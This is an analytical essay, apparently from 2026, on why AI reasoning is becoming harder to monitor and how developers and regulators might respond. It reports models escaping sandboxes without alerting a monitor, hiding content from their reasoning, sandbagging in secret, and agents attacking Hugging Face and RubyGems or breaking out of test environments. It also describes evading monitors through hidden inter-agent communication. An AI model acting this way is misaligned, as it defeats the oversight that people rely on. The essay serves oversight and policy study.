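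According to ifeng, the report puts Astra's no-CoT horizon at about 40 minutes, higher than the September estimate. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The simplified formula above predicts the same, because at a rate of even one slip per hundred sentences, at least one slip is almost certain in a text that long. AISI observed models doing this only when it explicitly asked them to, and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

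A separate experiment tested whether models could escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, without alerting a monitor. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it did not name, succeeded in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

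The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. More importantly, the monitor in this experiment saw only the model's actions. The result therefore shows that some recent models have become harder to monitor in general, but not whether their reasoning has become harder to read.

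AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the decline as a trend across frontier systems. Because the trend isn't confined to Astra, one company's choice of architecture is unlikely to explain all of it. Rising capability would explain it, but so would shared training practices, since leading developers all use reinforcement learning and can all train on text written by earlier models.

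Tests of finished models can't show whether rising capability or design decisions made them harder to read, because developers change the data, size, design and training together before AISI receives a model. The institute can measure the combined effect, but attributing it to a particular decision would require models that differ only in that decision. ifeng reports that the institute sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

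### An experiment that would separate the causes

The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which improved monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to read, comes close to such a comparison. In its simplest form, the method increases the average of

log₂ *p*(output | question, reasoning) − log₂ *p*(output | question).

If an output has a 25% probability given the question alone and 100% once a reader has seen the reasoning, the reasoning contributes two bits of information. The researchers got these improvements without building less capable models. The result shows that training choices can change monitorability, but not that they caused the decline in Astra.

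To find out what did, a developer could train a series of models that each differ from a common starting design in one decision:

- One model runs some of its layers twice, while the others run them once.
- One learns from a larger share of text written by earlier models.
- One goes through reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks.
- One learns from pretraining data without any discussion of how companies monitor reasoning.

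The developer would then compare versions that solve the same share of new problems when they are free to reason in writing. It should not match them on what they can do without writing (no-CoT capability), because that is one of the effects it wants to measure. If a change made one model more capable, the developer could use an earlier version of that model or train the other one until it caught up. It would measure each version's no-CoT capability and controllability, and how much misbehaviour a monitor catches.

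Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model has a monitorability score of 0.80 and a new looped model scores 0.60. An unlooped model as capable as the new one scores 0.66. The decline then divides into two parts:

0.80 − 0.60 = (0.80 − 0.66) + (0.66 − 0.60) = 0.14 + 0.06.

Greater capability would account for 0.14 and looping for 0.06. If the unlooped model also scored 0.60, looping would have made no difference at that level of capability. If it scored 0.80, the developer could have achieved the same capability without losing monitorability, though perhaps at a higher price.

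Testing the four changes one at a time would take five models, including the starting design. Training each model three times would help distinguish real effects from chance. Testing every combination would take 16 models before any repeats, but it might reveal effects that appear only when changes are combined. For example, a looped model might gain more from reinforcement learning than an ordinary one.

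A developer could start with small models, then repeat the most important comparison at a larger size. OpenAI trained a set of models on the same reinforcement learning tasks for its 2025 study, so it could add variants to a similar set. It could also test saved versions from different stages of Astra's training. If control over reasoning rose sharply at a stage when Astra's general ability barely changed, OpenAI would know to examine that stage first.

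## Whether one developer can hold back while its rivals do not

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

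Unwritten reasoning could create the same problem, because a developer might prefer to keep its model's reasoning in text but fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Withheld reasoning raises this problem much less, because a developer can show existing text to an auditor without making its product worse.

### A two-developer example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and each chooses between readable and unwritten reasoning. All the numbers here are invented. Each developer starts with a payoff of 10, which covers profit and anything else it cares about, such as its reputation or avoiding a disaster. A developer that switches to unwritten reasoning gets a better or cheaper model and takes customers worth 4 from a rival that has not switched. But each developer that switches also costs both of them 2, because an accident that nobody saw coming would hurt the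 whole industry. In symbols,

payoff = 10 + *g* × (own − rival) − *h* × (own + rival),

where "own" and "rival" are 1 for unwritten reasoning and 0 for readable reasoning, *g* = 4 and *h* = 2.

| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A switches | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B stays readable, A gets 12 by switching and 10 by staying. If B switches, A gets 6 by switching and 4 by staying. Each developer therefore does better by switching, whatever the other does. They end up with 6 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both stayed readable. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because a developer that switches keeps the whole gain but bears only half the harm.

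The example assumes that better performance only moves customers from one developer to the other. If unwritten reasoning also brought each developer new business worth more than 4, both would want to switch and neither would want an agreement. The public might still want one, because the table leaves out harm to everyone else.

### If the performance gain is small

If switching wins customers worth 1 instead of 4, a developer that switches alone gets 9, less than the 10 it had before. A developer that switches does itself 2 worth of harm, so if the gain is less than 2, neither has a reason to switch, even if the other does.

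Published comparisons using equal amounts of computing found little or no gain from a few loops, so the smaller number may be closer to the truth for now. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why many loops might not help either. A new layer gives a model room for more knowledge, while a loop only lets it apply the same knowledge again. Loops also use computing power that could generate more written tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must balance the two. Models learn to reason in text partly from examples of human reasoning, but nobody yet knows how to train one to keep looping internally until it has solved a hard problem.

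If restraint depends on the gain being small, it could end as soon as one developer finds a better training method. That developer's rivals might not know why its models had suddenly improved.

### If a model is too hard to monitor to deploy

Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that monitorability and control would probably become "a major bottleneck for responsible AI development quite soon". He argued that the same small flaw in a model's goals does more damage as the model becomes more capable. A responsible developer would therefore need more assurance before using each new model, and could not get it without being able to monitor the model.

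A developer wins no customers with a model it can't deploy. With a gain of 0, a developer that switches alone gets 8, so both keep their models' reasoning readable. If Carroll is right and the bottleneck applies to every developer, the bottleneck removes the dilemma without any agreement.

But Carroll was writing about responsible developers. If A refuses to deploy a model it cannot monitor and B has no such rule, B still gets 12 by switching and leaves A with 4. B's customers might object, since few businesses want software agents that break into other companies, but they would probably find out only after something had gone wrong.

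The bottleneck could also come too late, because a developer can add hidden reasoning gradually. Suppose the full switch takes four equal steps, and a model becomes too hard to monitor only at the fourth. Each step wins the developer customers worth 1 but does 0.5 of harm to both developers. Both take three steps and end up with 7 each, instead of the 6 they would have had with no bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore saves each of them only one of the four points they would have lost by competing. It would save more if most of the harm came with the last step, and nothing if a disaster happened at the second.

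Events so far give some support to this fear. OpenAI released both Astra and its successor despite declining monitorability, and has not defined the limit at which it promised to stop. OpenAI also wrote in its safety report on Astra that it probably could not reliably catch the model trying to underperform in secret. A developer in that position might not notice it had reached the bottleneck, because a model that hides its abilities looks safer than it is.

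Carroll could reply that the bottleneck has not been reached, because monitors that read both Astra's reasoning and its actions still work. That may be true, but a rule about deployment would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking an internal test. The expected bottleneck gives a responsible developer a good reason to seek a joint limit early, while its rivals still have little to lose by agreeing.

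### If breaking a rule carries a penalty

A penalty works if the developer expects it to cost more than switching would gain:

*g* − *h* < *d* × *F*,

where *F* is the penalty and *d* is the chance of getting caught. The left side is 2 in the original example, so a penalty of 3 is enough if detection is certain. If a regulator would catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 8, most of what each developer has at the start. The table shows one developer's payoff under each change.

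| | Both stay readable | It switches alone | It stays readable alone | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Gain of 1 instead of 4 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Models with unwritten reasoning can't be deployed | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Certain penalty of 3 for switching | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Developers could also punish each other. Suppose that they choose again every quarter, and that B will switch permanently if it sees A do so. A gains 2 in each quarter before B responds and loses 4 in each quarter afterwards. If δ is the weight that A gives to each quarter relative to the one before, and B responds after *k* quarters, A does better to stay readable as long as

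δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

With a weight of 0.8, restraint survives if B takes four quarters to respond (0.41) but not if it takes five (0.33, just under a third). Restraint is harder to sustain if A expects the next year to settle the competition, because A then gives little weight to anything later. The staff letter says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make some of them think this way.

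B might also retaliate for something that A never did. Pachocki was worried about this when he warned that confused reporting about Astra could set off a race. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the report "very bad if true", then welcomed Pachocki's assurance about Astra's depth. But Larsen had only OpenAI's word for it, and a rival with billions of dollars at stake might want more evidence.

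### What developers have said they will do

Korbak and colleagues' 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability has 41 authors, including eleven from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, who wrote as individuals. They recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in their models' system cards (safety reports) and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

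These recommendations would let a developer switch even to an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, as long as it considered the decision and documented it in the system card. Korbak and colleagues were wary of firm promises to preserve the chain of thought in its current form, because some ways of training a model's reasoning might make the model behave much better. They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems they noticed, but developers might then feel pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

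After the reports about Astra in September 2026, several people called for stronger, joint commitments from developers. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wanted several companies to commit to avoiding "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in a network's internal numbers. Korbak, her colleague at the time, hoped that developers would jointly commit never to train an unmonitorable model at frontier scale. Steven Adler wanted the industry to jointly rule out the most dangerous forms of training.

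Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagreed because he thought that readable reasoning was bound to fail eventually and that coordinating everyone around something so brittle was a bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break a useful safeguard early, without a long-term replacement. Achiam may be right about the long term, but an agreement could still be worthwhile if it lasted only until a replacement was ready.

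The people working on such an agreement soon lost their jobs. At the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been doing "cross-company work" on preserving the ability to monitor AI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He also wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

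The three researchers sent OpenAI a letter urging it to preserve the monitorability of its frontier models, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The letter, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Whoever is right about the dismissals, companies will need such rules to agree on a technical standard, because their engineers would have to discuss designs that the companies normally keep secret. Few engineers will do so if they think they could be fired for it.

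On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits unwritten reasoning. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could negotiate such a limit at those meetings.

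Antitrust law may make it difficult for developers to agree to hold back together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that companies that jointly slowed development could effectively be breaking the law, and that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing "to reduce the quality of their products". A pact to avoid a design that improves models could attract the same complaint. The newsletter suggests that the accord's clause on regular meetings might serve as the waiver, but no court has tested this.

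The most specific proposal from a developer came on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would be based partly on log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity measure that OpenAI linked to silent reasoning. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model that produced major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects more new abilities, and more difficulty auditing models with current methods, at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, which correspond to a probability of about 50%.

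A limit on perplexity would be incomplete. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, while other developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. The limit could also miss a developer that added loops after testing its model, unless the rules specified how many loops to use in the test.

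Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI was therefore willing to reveal a commercial secret for a reason it thought good enough. It has not yet published a comparable figure for its models' opaque serial depth.

Pachocki did not name any other developer that had agreed to his proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* leaves open whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have made a public commitment on unwritten reasoning, though Amodei has made a broader call for companies to pace development together. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that losing the chain of thought would be "a major tragedy".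 He was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but feared a slide towards many loops.

### Redwood's proposal for verified reporting

Redwood Research proposed on 10 September that companies report how much hidden reasoning their models can do and let outsiders check the reports. This would make it harder for a company to switch to hidden reasoning in secret, though the proposal sets no limit on such reasoning. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes.

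For these models, a company would publish opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without writing anything readable. To protect its design, it could give the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth. If it reported twice the depth of a 32-layer open model, for instance, rivals could not tell from the number alone whether it had built an ordinary 64-layer model or a 32-layer model that loops twice. The company would also publish how it calculated the figure, with trade secrets removed, and apply the same method to open models so that others could compare the results.

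Redwood suggests verifying the figure through staff interviews. This protects the company's design well, but it works only if employees feel safe talking to the evaluator, and some may not after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Depth also does not capture some kinds of hidden communication. Agents that shared parts of their key-value caches could exchange information that people cannot read while barely increasing the depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to describe in general terms how their agents communicate.

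A company could also, or instead, compare how much a new method improves a model's abilities with and without written reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a five-point rise in general ability has usually come with a three-point rise in ability without written reasoning. A new design that raised the first by five points and the second by nine would deserve attention even if its depth looked normal.

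Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, roughly every six months and perhaps whenever a new method greatly increased depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. In one suggested test, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one. The testers first tell it to avoid getting caught, then improve the instructions, and finally train it to evade the monitor, because without training it might hide how well it can do so.

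Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning. The company would state which designs concern it, what evidence would show that they are safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly how many researchers and how much computing each company devotes to such designs. These numbers would be harder to share than a depth figure, because rivals could learn from them what the company expects to work.

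Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property. If a company reported a sharp rise in depth and released a much better model soon afterwards, its rivals would suspect that the two were connected and might copy the change. But in the repeated version of the example, the prospect of a quick response stops A from switching. Verified figures would also have settled the argument over Astra's depth more convincingly than a post by OpenAI's chief scientist.

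### What the law requires

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU regulator for such models, by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report covers the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports by external evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the full code.

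According to TNW, the code requires companies to report on their models but not to keep reasoning readable. The five samples would be less helpful if a model did not write out its reasoning, because the AI Office would see only the inputs and outputs. Five is also too few to find rare misconduct. If a model misbehaved in 2% of runs, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one sample showed it (1 − 0.98⁵). The samples are more useful for checking whether the evaluation makes sense.

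In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not improve capabilities at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the systems. They begin with the incidents of 2026, of which the attack on Hugging Face was only one. OpenAI's agents also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

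When something like this leads to a lawsuit, a court may need to know what the agent was trying to do and whether the developer could have foreseen it. Readable reasoning can help answer both questions. Without it, a victim may find it harder to prove that the developer was at fault, which could give developers a legal reason to prefer unwritten reasoning. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by presuming that a developer was at fault if it used a model whose reasoning nobody could examine. In the two-developer example, this rule would discourage switching if it added more than 2 to the expected cost of doing so. Regulators would not have to discover the switch in advance, but the rule would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

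A legislature could also set a maximum depth or require independent audits. Pachocki wrote in September that companies' voluntary safety frameworks should become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. A legal requirement would ease the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. The White House Accord says its steps might eventually become law, but it currently creates no legal duties.

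### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies when a model goes on sale does not cover one that its developer uses only internally. The deadline for the EU's Model Report, for example, depends on the model reaching the market. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to test each other's models, but only commercially available ones, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. They would use each other's APIs, which do not normally return raw reasoning. Such tests could reveal bad behaviour but would provide little evidence of how much reasoning a model had left unwritten.

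Internal use also weakens Carroll's bottleneck. A developer might decide that a model is too hard to monitor to sell and still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. It would gain from switching without deploying the model to customers. Redwood's proposal would still cover such a model if it was near the frontier. The proposal includes internal prototypes so that public understanding of monitorability can keep up with research on new architectures, and because a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in its development.

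OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors cover internal use of its models. Apollo Research will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards while working inside the company. But thezvi describes limits on what the assessors can publish. Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, cannot publish any results about internal models. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which would include its promise to limit further losses of monitorability.

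Anthropic promised its evaluators access similar to an employee's and chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies with other significant business ties to a developer should not do this job. Independence would matter even more under a joint agreement, because competitors as well as the public would have to trust the report.

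### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement among the leading American companies would leave out foreign developers and perhaps some American ones. Adding a third developer, C, to the example shows whether A and B should still hold back if C refuses to. Suppose a developer that switches takes customers worth 4 in total, half from each rival that stays readable, and everyone still loses 2 from each switch.

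If only C switches, it gets 12, while A and B get 6 each. If A and B give up their agreement and switch too, all three get 4. So A and B do better by keeping their agreement, even though C is taking their customers. But either could get 8 by breaking it alone, so they would still need verification and penalties. If the customers at stake were worth more than 8 instead of 4, A and B would do better to abandon the agreement together.

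An agreement among the leaders is easier to keep when an outsider's models are well behind, because the outsider would win fewer customers. The leaders could also agree in advance on what would release them from the agreement, such as independent evidence that an outsider had gained a large advantage from unwritten reasoning. Otherwise, either of them could use a rumour about a rival as an excuse to leave.

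Open-weight developers would be the easiest to check, because anyone can calculate the depth of a published design. They would also have the least control after release, because if a looped model worked with many loops, anyone who downloaded it could run it with more.
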